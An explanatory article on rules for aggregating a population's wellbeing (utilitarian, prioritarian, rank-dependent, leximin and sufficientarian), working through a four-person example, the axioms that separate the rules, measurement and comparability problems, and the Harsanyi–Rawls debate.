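# Utilitarian, prioritarian, sufficientarian and leximin rules for aggregating a population's wellbeing

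## What is an aggregation rule, and how do the main rules differ?

An aggregation rule ranks outcomes from best to worst based on the wellbeing of everyone in a population. Economists call it a social welfare function or a social welfare ordering. Philosophers mostly discuss the same rules under the names of moral views, such as utilitarianism and prioritarianism. The rules matter whenever someone has to choose between helping some people and helping others, as health services, tax authorities and aid charities do.

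The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes the usual setting. The same n people exist in every outcome (populations that vary in size raise further difficulties). In each outcome, every person i has a wellbeing level wᵢ, a number that represents how well their whole life goes. These levels are comparable between people, though the rules differ in how much comparability they require. Each outcome can then be written as a list of levels, such as (1, 4, 6, 9), and an aggregation rule ranks these lists. Rights, deserts and promises count only insofar as they change someone's level. Philosophers call this restriction welfarism. Many reject it, but the rules below all assume it.

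Without an aggregation rule, "promote wellbeing" tells an agent only to prefer higher levels to lower ones, which is enough only when nobody has to lose for somebody else to gain. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that if people always want more, giving every good to one person leaves no such improvement to make, because nobody else can gain unless that person loses. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, starts from the need for such a rule in public decisions on health care, infrastructure, schools and poverty. For AI systems, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment becomes a problem of social choice as soon as a system's decisions affect more than one person, and that the standard method of training on human feedback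 mostly avoids this problem. Any particular rule rests on value judgements, as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes in a short survey that gives the sum and the minimum as common choices.

### Four people and four options

In the example used in the rest of this section, four people start at wellbeing levels of 1, 4, 6 and 9, and a level of 5 counts as enough. An agent can bring about one of four outcomes.

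| Option | Levels | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4, 9, 10) | third person gains 3, fourth gains 1 |
| B | (2, 4, 8, 9) | first person gains 1, third gains 2 |
| C | (1, 5, 6, 9) | second person gains 1 |
| D | (3, 4, 6, 9) | first person gains 2 |

Nobody loses under any of the options, but each option, compared with any other, is better for somebody and worse for somebody else. Wanting everyone to be better off is therefore not enough to choose between them. An agent that picks one has weighed one person's gain against another's, even if nobody wrote the weights down.

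### The rules

The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

or by the mean, which is the sum divided by n and gives the same ranking as long as n stays fixed. Option A comes first with 24. A unit of wellbeing counts the same wherever it lands, and it follows, in Endriss's example, that an outcome with one person at 101 and another at 0 beats an outcome with both at 50.

The prioritarian rule passes each level through a function g before adding:

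g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Here g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so it always rises with wellbeing, but more and more slowly. If g is the square root, for example, a rise in wellbeing from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 and a rise from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16, so the same unit counts about two and a half times as much for the worse-off person. B then ranks first at 9.24, ahead of D at 9.18 and A at 9.16.

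There are as many prioritarian rules as there are suitable functions g. Adler and Norheim (2022), in the *Introduction* to the volume *Prioritarianism in Practice*, trace the best-known group to the economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 article on measuring inequality. It uses

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

for positive levels of wellbeing, where γ is the inequality-aversion parameter. A small gain at level w then has the weight w^(−γ). At γ = 0 every weight is 1 and the rule is the plain sum. At γ = ½ the ranking is that of the square roots, and a small gain at level 1 weighs three times as much as one at level 9. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and economists put the logarithm in its place. The choice of γ can change the decision: under the logarithm D overtakes B. A second group, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, uses g(w) = −e^(−βw) with β above zero.

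A rank-dependent rule attaches the weight to a person's place in the order instead of to the person's level. Sort the levels from lowest to highest, write w₍₁₎ for the lowest and w₍ₙ₎ for the highest, and compute

k₁w₍₁₎ + k₂w₍₂₎ + … + kₙw₍ₙ₎, with k₁ > k₂ > … > kₙ > 0

The worst-off person gets the weight k₁ whether that person's level is 1 or 50. With weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, options B and D tie at 45, because D gives the worst-off person one more unit than B does, at weight 4, and the third person two fewer, at weight 2 each. D wins if the first weight rises to 5, and B wins if it falls to 3.5. Economists also call these rules generalised Gini rules.

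Maximin carries the concern for the bottom all the way and ranks outcomes by the lowest level alone:

min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

D comes first, because its lowest level is 3. A and C tie with each other and with doing nothing, since all three leave somebody at 1. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest levels, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. C beats A because its second-lowest level is 5 and A's is 4. The full order is D, B, C, A.

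Leximin ranks every pair of lists, but no formula can give each list a numerical score so that better lists always score higher. Endriss takes this result from the economist Hervé Moulin and adds that rank weights of 1, α, α², and so on come ever closer to leximin as α shrinks towards zero. Adler and Norheim consider the lack of scores a practical drawback, because a policy analyst who has scores can average them over uncertain results.

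The remaining rules draw a line θ at "enough". They formalise sufficientarianism, a view in which Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, following the philosopher Paula Casal, distinguish two claims. The positive thesis is that lifting people over the line is desirable. The negative thesis is that distribution above the line is of no concern. The simplest formal version is the headcount:

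number of people with wᵢ < θ (fewer is better)

Under the headcount, C wins because it is the only option that brings somebody up to 5. The other three leave two people below the line, as at the start, so none of them counts as an improvement, even though D lifts the worst-off person from 1 to 3. Results like this make the headcount unpopular, and *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) reports that even some sufficientarians reject it as a guide to redistribution.

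They also study rules that measure how far below the line people are. The plainest of these is the total shortfall:

sum of (θ − wᵢ) over everyone with wᵢ < θ (less is better)

D now comes first, with a shortfall of 3. Changes above the line still don't count, so A ties with the starting point at 5, even though it adds four units of wellbeing in total. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, describe a more general form that first applies a function g to the wellbeing levels, so that it can weigh deep shortfalls more heavily than shallow ones.

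The last threshold rule gives people below the line absolute priority without forgetting everybody else. It uses two scores, here in the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

first score: g(min(w₁, θ)) + … + g(min(wₙ, θ))

second score: max(w₁, θ) + … + max(wₙ, θ)

The first score counts everyone above the line as being exactly on it, so it depends only on wellbeing below the line. The second score depends only on wellbeing above the line and is used when two outcomes tie on the first. The rule is therefore prioritarian among the badly off and utilitarian among the well off, and no gain to the well off, however large, can make up for a loss to the badly off. Some versions also use g above the line.

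| Rule | Start | A | B | C | D | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 24 | 23 | 21 | 22 | A |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 5.5 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 8.45 | 9.16 | 9.24 | 8.69 | 9.18 | B |
| Rank weights 4, 3, 2, 1 | 37 | 44 | 45 | 40 | 45 | B and D |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | D |
| Leximin (place, no score) | 5th | 4th | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | D |
| Headcount below 5 (fewer is better) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | C |
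| Total shortfall below 5 (less is better) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Absolute priority below 5, with square roots (first score; second score) | 7.47; 25 | 7.47; 29 | 7.89; 27 | 7.71; 25 | 8.20; 25 | D |

Every option ranks first under some rule. A has the highest sum but ranks last under leximin. D ranks first most often, but this is no evidence in its favour, because several of the rules are similar and different starting levels would produce different winners.

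### Where the rules came from

The sum is by far the oldest rule. Jeremy Bentham made total happiness his test for laws in the late eighteenth century, and utilitarian thinking has shaped economics, law and public policy ever since. The general concept of a social welfare function, of which the sum is one example, dates from a 1938 article by Abram Bergson, and Paul Samuelson took it up in 1947. Kenneth Arrow's study of social choice interrupted this work in 1951. As Adler and Norheim explain, Arrow allowed only each person's own ranking of the outcomes as input, which leaves no way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Amartya Sen allowed comparable wellbeing numbers again in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* in 1970. A year later, John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that society's basic institutions should be arranged to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Leximin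 is a rough translation of his idea, though he measured people's position by goods such as income and opportunity rather than by wellbeing. During the 1970s, Peter Hammond, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and other economists worked out which axioms lead to leximin and which to the sum, and John Weymark proposed the generalised Gini rule in 1981. Harry Frankfurt stated the sufficientarian view in 1987, writing that what matters morally is "not that everyone should have the same but that each should have enough". Prioritarianism was the last to gain philosophers' attention, through a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit, although economists had by then used the formula for two decades without the name.

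### Five axioms

Examples like these show that the rules disagree. To explain why, economists and philosophers use axioms, which are conditions that a ranking might have to meet. Five axioms account for most of the disagreement.

The strong Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. By this principle, (1, 4, 6, 10) is better than (1, 4, 6, 9). Maximin violates the principle because it scores both outcomes at 1. The headcount and the total shortfall also violate it, and more seriously. If four people at (6, 7, 8, 9) each gain one unit, neither rule counts this as an improvement, but maximin does.

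Anonymity requires that it make no difference which person has which level of wellbeing, so (1, 4, 6, 9) and (9, 6, 4, 1) must be equally good. All the rules above meet this requirement.

Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, transferring wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the first loses exactly as much as the second gains, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, (7, 5, 25, 5) must rank above (10, 2, 25, 5), because three units have passed from the first person to the second. The utilitarian rule is indifferent between the two, since both sum to 42. The headcount can even rank such a transfer as a loss. Alcantud and colleagues set "enough" at one half on a scale from 0 to 1 and take two people at 5/8 and 0, with everyone else at 1. Moving a quarter from the first to the second leaves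 them at 3/8 and 1/4, so both are now below the threshold, where only one was before.

Some authors use a weaker version of this axiom, which requires only that such a transfer never make things worse. The utilitarian sum satisfies that version, though Endriss remarks that it does so "only in a very weak sense". Only the stricter form separates utilitarians from prioritarians.

Separability means that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on how its outcomes are ranked. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares (5, 5, 5, 5) with (10, 3, 5, 5), where the last two people are at 5 either way. If those two are moved to 80 and 30 in both outcomes, the pair becomes (5, 5, 80, 30) and (10, 3, 80, 30), and separability requires the ranking to stay the same. The rank-dependent rule with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 violates this condition. It ranks the first outcome higher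 in the first pair, by 50 to 47, but the second outcome higher in the second pair, by 182 to 175. This happens because the person at 10 is the best off of four in the first pair but second from the bottom in the second, where a gain has three times the weight. Maximin violates the condition in a different way. It ranks (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) equally, but if the first person rises to 11 in both, it ranks (11, 7, 8) higher. It is disputed whether unaffected people should influence the ranking, so violating separability is not necessarily a fault.

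Continuity requires that a strict ranking survive small enough changes in people's levels of wellbeing. Leximin violates it. Leximin ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100) because the worst off are tied and the second worst off has 9 instead of 7. But if everyone in the first list loses any amount, however small, the ranking flips, because the worst-off person in that list is now below the worst-off person in the other. Threshold rules can also violate continuity. If the threshold for having enough is 5, the absolute-priority rule ranks (5, 100) above (5, 50) but (4.99, 100) below it. The headcount rule counts a person at 4.99 as falling short and a person at 5 as having enough, so the same small change can undo a strict ranking. Total shortfall satisfies continuity, because a person just below the threshold adds almost nothing to the total.

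| Rule | Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean | yes | yes | no (indifferent) | yes | yes |
| Prioritarian sum | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank-dependent | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Maximin | no | yes | no (often indifferent) | no | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Headcount | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Total shortfall | no | yes | no (often indifferent) | yes | yes |
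| Absolute priority below the line | yes | yes | no (indifferent above the line) | yes | no |

### Why only one family meets them all

The prioritarian row is the only one in the table without a "no". A theorem shows that, for a group of at least three people, any ranking of wellbeing lists that meets all five axioms is a prioritarian ranking for some function g.

The proof has two steps, and Adler and colleagues give both while proving a more general result about risk. Pareto, anonymity, separability and continuity together imply that the ranking must follow the sum of g(w) for some continuous, increasing g, a result that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1959. Roughly, separability makes the rate of exchange between any two people's levels independent of everyone else's, so each person contributes a separate term to a total. Anonymity then gives every term the same form. The condition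 of three people is needed because, in a group of two, setting aside an unaffected person leaves only one, and Pareto already decides such cases, so separability adds nothing.

Pigou-Dalton then fixes the shape of g. Put one person at x and another at y, and move both to the midpoint. That is a transfer of the approved kind, so it has to raise the total:

2 × g((x + y)/2) > g(x) + g(y)

A continuous function for which this holds at every pair of different levels is strictly concave, which is the definition of a prioritarian g.

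The theorem is sometimes taken as an argument for prioritarianism, and it is one for anyone who accepts all five axioms. Utilitarians reject the strict Pigou-Dalton principle, defenders of rank-dependent rules reject separability, and those who want absolute priority for the worst off or for people below a threshold must reject continuity. The theorem also does not specify g, so a prioritarian with γ close to zero will agree with a utilitarian in nearly every practical case, while one with a very high γ will seldom disagree with leximin.

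The sum and leximin, which most introductions present as opposites, are the two extremes of a single family of rules that becomes available when continuity is relaxed. Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, keep Pareto, anonymity, separability and the weaker form of Pigou-Dalton, but require continuity only between thresholds. In the resulting family, thresholds divide the scale of wellbeing into bands, each band has absolute priority over the bands above it, and within a band the rule is a sum of g(w). With no thresholds, this is the utilitarian or prioritarian sum. With one, it is the absolute-priority rule. If the thresholds are so dense that one lies between any two levels, it is leximin.

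People can agree on a ranking for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that any ranking which meets Pareto, anonymity, Pigou-Dalton and continuity can also be written as total wellbeing minus a measure of inequality. Under the square-root rule, for example, option A scores the same as an outcome in which all four people are at 5.25, and B scores the same as one in which all four are at 5.34. Multiplying the unrounded levels by four gives 20.99 for A, which is its total of 24 minus 3.01 for inequality, and 21.36 for B, which is its total of 23 minus 1.64, so B still ranks higher. A prioritarian will say this is because the person B helps is badly off, and an egalitarian will say it is because the gaps in A are wider.

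## What must be measurable before each rule can be applied?

The four-person example assumed wellbeing levels such as 1, 4, 6 and 9. In practice somebody has to produce these numbers, and wellbeing can't be measured directly the way weight can. Some rules need much less information than others. A government may be able to apply leximin without knowing how much people gain, or the utilitarian sum without knowing who is worse off.

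### Levels, differences and ratios

Wellbeing numbers can support three kinds of comparison between people. Comparing levels shows that the first person, at 1, is worse off than the second, at 4. Comparing differences shows that the third person's gain of 3 under option A is larger than the first person's gain of 2 under option D. Comparing ratios shows how many times better off one person is than another, which makes sense only if the scale's zero isn't arbitrary. For example, 20 kilograms is twice 10 because zero kilograms means no mass. A day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as a day at 10, because zero degrees is only the point at which water freezes. Differences in Celsius can still be compared, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

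Economists find out which comparisons a rule needs by changing the numbers that represent wellbeing and checking whether the rule still ranks the options the same way. If only levels are comparable, the list (1, 4, 6, 9) is equivalent to the list of its square roots, (1, 2, 2.45, 3), because both put the same people in the same order. A rule that chooses differently when the square roots are used is responding to a feature of the numbers that corresponds to nothing in people's lives. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, use the term "invariance axiom" for the requirement that a rule rank the options the same way under any two sets of numbers that support the same meaningful statements.

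The sum fails this test when only comparisons of levels are meaningful. If every level in the four options is replaced by its square root, adding the new numbers is the same as applying the square-root rule to the original levels, and B replaces A in first place. Leximin's ranking doesn't change, with D still first, because taking square roots preserves the order of the levels.

Leximin fails a different test, in which people's gains can be compared but nobody can say who is worse off. Adding 10 to all of the first person's numbers, and leaving everyone else's unchanged, should then make no difference to the ranking. The sum still ranks A first, with 34 against 33, 31 and 32. Leximin, however, now treats the first person as the best off of the four, and its order changes to C, A, B, D, so D, which it had ranked first, comes last.

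### What each rule needs

| Rule | Relabellings that never change its ranking | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin and leximin | any increasing function, the same for everyone | levels |
| Sum or mean | w becomes aᵢ + bw, where each person may have a different aᵢ | differences |
| Rank-dependent | w becomes a + bw, the same for everyone | levels and differences |
| Prioritarian, power form | w becomes bw, the same for everyone | levels and differences, with a true zero |
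| Prioritarian, exponential form | w becomes a + w, the same for everyone | levels and differences, with a fixed unit |
| Headcount | any increasing function for each person that leaves the line in place | the line |
| Total shortfall | distances from the line all multiplied by the same b | the line, and differences below it |

(In every row, b is above zero.)

According to Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, a utilitarian needs comparable differences in wellbeing but not comparable levels, and a prioritarian needs both. This is because the utilitarian only has to know whether the winners gain more than the losers lose, and the prioritarian also has to know where on the scale each gain falls.

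Threshold rules need a line that represents the same level of wellbeing for everyone. Option C won under the headcount because it took the second person from 4 to 5. But if this person is harder to please than the others and reports one point less than they would in the same condition, the second person already had enough, and C lifts nobody over the line. The headcount requires only this common line. Total shortfall also requires a common unit below the line, and the absolute-priority rule, in the version with square roots, requires everything that the power form of prioritarianism requires.

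### The zero problem

Under the power form, with its weight of w^(−γ), the ratio between two people's weights depends on where the scale starts. With γ = 1, a gain at level 2 counts four times as much as an equal gain at level 8, because ½ is four times ⅛. If the scale's starting point is moved so that everybody's level is 2 higher, the same two people are at 4 and 10, and the gain to the worse-off person counts only 2.5 times as much, even though neither their lives nor the gap between them has changed.

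A different choice of zero point can also change the decision. Under the square-root rule, B beat A by 9.24 to 9.16. With 2 added to every level, A beats B by 10.96 to 10.93, so the agent helps the two people who were already best off.

One natural zero is the worst alternative, even an unattainable one, which d'Aspremont and Gevers give as a case where ratios make sense. No level is then negative, but somebody has to judge how bad the worst possible life is, and that judgment matters most for the people closest to zero. At γ = 1, a gain to a person at 0.1 weighs 80 times as much as the same gain to a person at 8, and at zero the weight is infinite. Another natural zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Worse lives would then have negative levels, for which the square root and the logarithm have no real value.

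The exponential form of Kolm and Pollak doesn't depend on where zero is set, because adding a constant to every level multiplies all weights by the same factor. But it does depend on the unit. With β = 0.1, a gain at level 2 weighs 1.8 times as much as one at level 8. If an analyst moves from a 0–10 scale to a 0–100 scale and leaves β alone, the same two people are at 20 and 80 and the ratio is 403. This is a smaller problem in practice than the choice of zero, since dividing β by 10 corrects it exactly. A prioritarian could similarly correct for a known shift of zero, but two analysts may start from different zeros with no fact to settle which is right. No strictly concave g gives a ranking that stays the same under both a common shift and a common change of unit.

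### From Arrow's theorem to leximin

The invariance axioms come from the attempt to escape Arrow's 1951 theorem, which uses only people's own rankings of the options. Arrow also required independence, meaning that the ranking of two options depends only on people's evaluations of those two. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) restates his result in terms of invariance. With at least three options and only people's own rankings as input, the only rules that satisfy independence and strong Pareto are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's strict preferences always prevail.

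Using only each person's own ranking of the options discards a lot of information. With four people, four options and no ties, the separate rankings can form 331,776 patterns. If wellbeing levels are comparable between people, all sixteen person-option pairs fall into one common order, and about 21 trillion such orders are possible. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

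Comparing gains only within each person's life doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem, as Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970. Each person's wellbeing is then measured like temperature, on a scale with its own zero and unit, so "I gain more from this than from that" makes sense but "I gain more than you" doesn't. Arrow's independence condition requires the rule to rank two options using only each person's numbers for those two. If someone rates them 3 and 7, a change of zero and unit can turn the ratings into any other pair in the same order, just as an increasing relabelling can. For example, subtracting 3 and multiplying by 25 gives 0 and 100. Comparing the sizes of two gains takes at least three numbers, so the rule can't use the extra information and Arrow's theorem still applies.

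One way around this is to construct a common unit. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's wellbeing so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds the scores. This requires no comparisons between people, but it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow objected that adding an option everyone considers worst can change the ranking of the top options. Among the four options, A wins with a score of 2 and B comes second with 1.17. If we add a fifth option that leaves everyone with a wellbeing of 0, which no one would want, D wins with 3.37 and A falls to third with 3.13.

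If only gains in wellbeing can be compared between people, the sum can be applied but few other rules can. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the sum is the only rule that meets independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and invariance to separate shifts of each person's zero. For two people, consider (2, 8) and (5, 5), which have the same total. The invariance axiom allows us to subtract 2 from the first person's level in both outcomes and 5 from the second person's, which gives (0, 3) and (3, 0). Anonymity makes these equally good, so the original lists must be equally good too. The same method works for any two lists with equal totals, and strong Pareto then ranks a list with a larger total higher. For larger groups, the argument is applied to two people at a time.

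Peter Hammond's 1976 argument for leximin relies on comparing levels of wellbeing between people. Its equity axiom applies when two people's interests conflict, nobody else is affected, and one of the two is worse off than the other under both options. The option that is better for the worse-off person must then rank higher. Together with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, this axiom implies leximin.

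d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that the equity axiom itself nearly follows from a limit on information. Assume separability, and assume that levels are comparable but gains are not. Suppose the worse-off person would be at 2 under one option and 1 under the other, while the better-off person would be at 8 and 9. If the rule sides with the worse-off person here, it must do so in every such conflict, because an increasing relabelling can turn 1, 2, 8 and 9 into 1, 1.01, 8 and 9,000. A rule that may not look at the size of gains has to favour the worse-off person always or never. "Never" leads to leximax, which puts the best off first, and once that is excluded only leximin remains.

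The two rules thus share independence, Pareto, anonymity and separability, and differ only in which comparisons between people they allow. The theorems are therefore weaker arguments for either rule than they may look. As d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge, the sum is indifferent to who is worse off because one of its axioms forbids comparing levels of wellbeing. Similarly, leximin disregards the size of gains because one of its axioms forbids comparing them. Someone who believes that both comparisons are possible has no reason to accept either restriction. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves thought it natural to allow both once any comparisons between people are allowed.

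Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that if levels and differences are both comparable but the scale has no true zero, a continuous ranking that respects Pareto must follow a score equal to average wellbeing plus a second term. This term depends only on people's distances from the average, and doubles when all the distances double. The rank-dependent rules fit this form, as does the sum, for which the second term is zero. The power form of prioritarianism doesn't fit, because it needs a scale with a true zero.

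### Is prioritarianism only utilitarianism on another scale?

Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, doubts that prioritarianism is intelligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out the rescaling argument associated with him. A prioritarian rule applies a function g to each person's wellbeing w and sums the results. Anyone who instead measures wellbeing by w* = g(w) will call the same rule utilitarian, so the two camps seem to have nothing left to disagree about.

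Under option B, the first person gains 1 and the third gains 2 on the original scale. On the square-root scale, the first gains 0.41 and the third 0.38. A prioritarian and a utilitarian who uses the square-root scale both rank B above the other options, but for different reasons. The prioritarian says that the third person gains more but that the first person's gain matters more, while the utilitarian says that the first person gains more.

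The usual reply to relabelling prioritarianism as utilitarianism on a different scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from Matthew Adler, is that the two scales disagree about who gains more. A measure of wellbeing must be plausible on its own, not chosen to fit a moral ranking someone already holds. The relabelling also works in reverse, because the plain sum of w is the square-root rule applied to w², so a prioritarian could equally call utilitarians prioritarians. The argument does show that "utilitarian" and "prioritarian" have no definite meaning until someone specifies what makes two gains equal.

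Gambles offer one possible way to compare differences in wellbeing. Suppose that, for Leila's own wellbeing, a guaranteed level of 5 is exactly as good as an even chance of 4 or 6. On one view, this is what it means for the steps from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6 to be equal. Broome builds this link between gambles and wellbeing into his measure. The link matters because of a theorem he adapted from the economist John Harsanyi. Rabinowicz (2001) summarises the theorem in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* as follows: given some seemingly mild assumptions, the value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of its values for individuals. Rabinowicz starts by asking whether this leaves room for giving priority to the worse off.

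Hammitt denies that choices between gambles can show which measure tracks wellbeing. A person who picks the gamble with the highest expected utility also picks the one with the highest square, cube or logarithm of expected utility, so long as the numbers are positive. The choices therefore fit all these measures equally well. Leila might also dislike risk for reasons unrelated to how much better 6 is than 5.

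If gambles can't fix the size of a gain, the reply to Broome depends on direct judgements such as "this change did more for her than that one did for him". These judgements give a scale only if they are consistent with one another in certain ways. Many people make them with some confidence, but a prioritarian who wants a weight of exactly 2.5 needs them to be far more precise than they usually are.

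The difficulty arises only for rules that add up a function of each person's level. Relabelling can't turn a rank-dependent rule into a sum, because every such sum satisfies separability and rank-dependent rules violate it. Leximin doesn't depend on the size of gains.

### Evidence on the 0–10 scale

One argument that wellbeing can be compared between people doesn't rely on surveys. Adler and Decancq (2021) propose in *Well-Being Measurement* that two people with the same preferences and the same attributes, such as health, income and length of life, are equally well off. It would be odd to deny this while agreeing that nothing else affects wellbeing. The principle also extends to differences in wellbeing. If Stacey would gain more from change A than from change B, and Thom's situation before and after B would be identical to hers, then Stacey's gain from A is larger than Thom's gain from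 B. But the principle doesn't cover comparisons between people who want different things from life, and a public authority deals mostly with such people.

Governments usually measure wellbeing by asking people to rate it. The standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. Layard and Oparina (2026) report in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that almost 90% of OECD governments now include some version of this question in their surveys. To add or average the answers, an analyst has to assume that a one-point step represents the same change in wellbeing everywhere on a person's scale, and the same change for one person as for another.

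If the steps on a wellbeing scale are uneven, comparing average answers can rank two groups in the wrong order. Two people who both answer 5 have a lower average than two who answer 2 and 9 (5 against 5.5). But if true wellbeing is the square root of each answer, the first pair has the higher average (2.24 against 2.21).

Layard and Oparina cite two findings as evidence that the points on a wellbeing scale are evenly spaced. When people answer the question again later, their answers vary by about the same amount at every point of the scale. And people who mark a position on a continuous line give answers similar to those of people who choose a whole number. The first finding is suggestive, but it shows equal steps only if real wellbeing, and people's mistakes in reporting it, fluctuate equally at the top and bottom. The second shows that the number of marks on the scale makes little difference,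 but people who compress the upper end of the scale could do the same on the line.

They offer a broader argument for comparability between people. Answers correlate substantially with objective facts about people's lives and with what they do, which would be hard to explain if everyone used a private scale. They concede that comparability is "surely not perfect", and the correlations leave room for large differences. Someone who never answers below 4 or above 8 will report a one-point rise where someone who uses the whole scale reports 2.5. Answers can still correlate with those facts across thousands of people, but a rule that compares these two people will give the wrong result. Hammitt treats both even spacing and comparability as strong assumptions, and adds that there is no objective way to compare the size of two gains even within one person's life.

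Layard and Oparina's own survey raises Broome's puzzle. They asked people in the United Kingdom how important it is to raise somebody by one point from various starting levels, and told them to rely on their own understanding of what each level means. The median respondent rated a step from 9 to 10 about half as important as a step from 2 to 3. This could reflect priority for the worse off, but a strict utilitarian who thinks the top step improves somebody's life less would also rate it as less important.

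### A year is not a life

Adler and Decancq explain that the rules in this literature in principle take as input how well a person's whole life goes. They call a score for one year "sublifetime" wellbeing. Even a perfect answer to the survey question would measure something other than the input these rules need. Someone who scores six every year and lives to 80 probably has a better life than someone who scores eight every year and dies at 30. It is also not always clear which period a survey answer covers. Hammitt mentions present wellbeing, expected future wellbeing and the whole life as possible readings.

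If a life's wellbeing is the sum of the wellbeing in each of its years, which is disputed, a utilitarian can use either yearly or lifetime scores. Adding up everyone's yearly scores over time gives the same total as adding up their lifetime scores.

Under a prioritarian rule, the two procedures can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose two people live for two years each. One has a level of 2 and then 8, the other 8 and then 2, so each life totals 10. An alternative policy would keep both people at 4.8 in both years, for a total of 9.6 each. Applied to each year's levels, the square-root rule ranks the alternative higher, by 4.38 to 4.24 in each year, because it removes the inequality within each year. But the two lifetime totals were already equal, and the alternative leaves both people with worse lives.

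Much of the economic literature uses single-period models, in which everyone lives equally long and nothing changes over time. Adler and Decancq call this simplification "quite unrealistic" and defend it only because it is easier to work with. Similarly, a ministry with one survey wave per year can rank people by how they are doing now, but those at the bottom may include some whose lives as a whole have gone very well.

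## Why count everyone's gains equally, and whom does the sum neglect?

If both levels and gains are comparable between people, d'Aspremont and Gevers's derivation no longer supports the sum, and a utilitarian needs a moral reason for giving a unit of wellbeing the same weight whoever receives it. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) observe that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took adding up wellbeing for granted. They credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it, in the 1950s.

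### An equal chance of being anyone

One of Harsanyi's arguments starts from a person who has to choose for a society without knowing which of its members they will be. It has four steps.

1. An impartial judgement about a society is the choice a rational person would make with an equal chance of being each of its members. Option A from the four-person example becomes a lottery with a one-in-four chance each of living at 1, 4, 9 and 10.
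2. In each person's place, the chooser takes on that person's tastes. Someone who hates opera must still count a night at the opera as a benefit in the life of an opera lover.
3. A rational person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up.
4. The utility of a life is simply its wellbeing level.

The value of an outcome is then

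(1/n)w₁ + (1/n)w₂ + … + (1/n)wₙ

which is the mean, so the chooser ranks the four options exactly as the utilitarian rule does, with A first.

An online essay, *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, quotes Harsanyi's claim that the mean follows "without any additional ethical postulates" once the impartial chooser is rational. This understates the ethical content of the first two steps. Giving the chooser an equal chance of being each person is already a view about what fairness requires, and so is judging each life by the tastes of the person living it. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the economist Philippe Mongin (2001) denied that William Vickrey's earlier version of the argument had any ethical significance, because it lacked anything like the second step.

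John Rawls denied the first step. His choosers also stand behind a "veil of ignorance", but they may not use probabilities at all, and he argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position, as maximin does. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) treats the dispute as a problem of choice without known probabilities, for which decision theorists have proposed four criteria. They give three different answers in the four-person example:

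- The principle of insufficient reason treats all positions as equally likely, which restores Harsanyi's answer and selects A.
- Maximin selects D.
- Minimax regret compares what each person gets with the most that any option would have given that same person, and keeps the largest gap as small as possible. It selects B, where no gap exceeds 1.
- Hurwicz's criterion weighs the best result against the worst, and with equal weights it selects D.

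Banning probabilities therefore doesn't lead to maximin without a further argument. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi replied that maximin produces absurd decisions. Somebody who followed it would turn down an excellent job in another city for a dull one at home, because the plane might crash on the way.

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the third step. She holds that a rational chooser may give extra weight to the worse possibilities, which leads to a rank-dependent rule.

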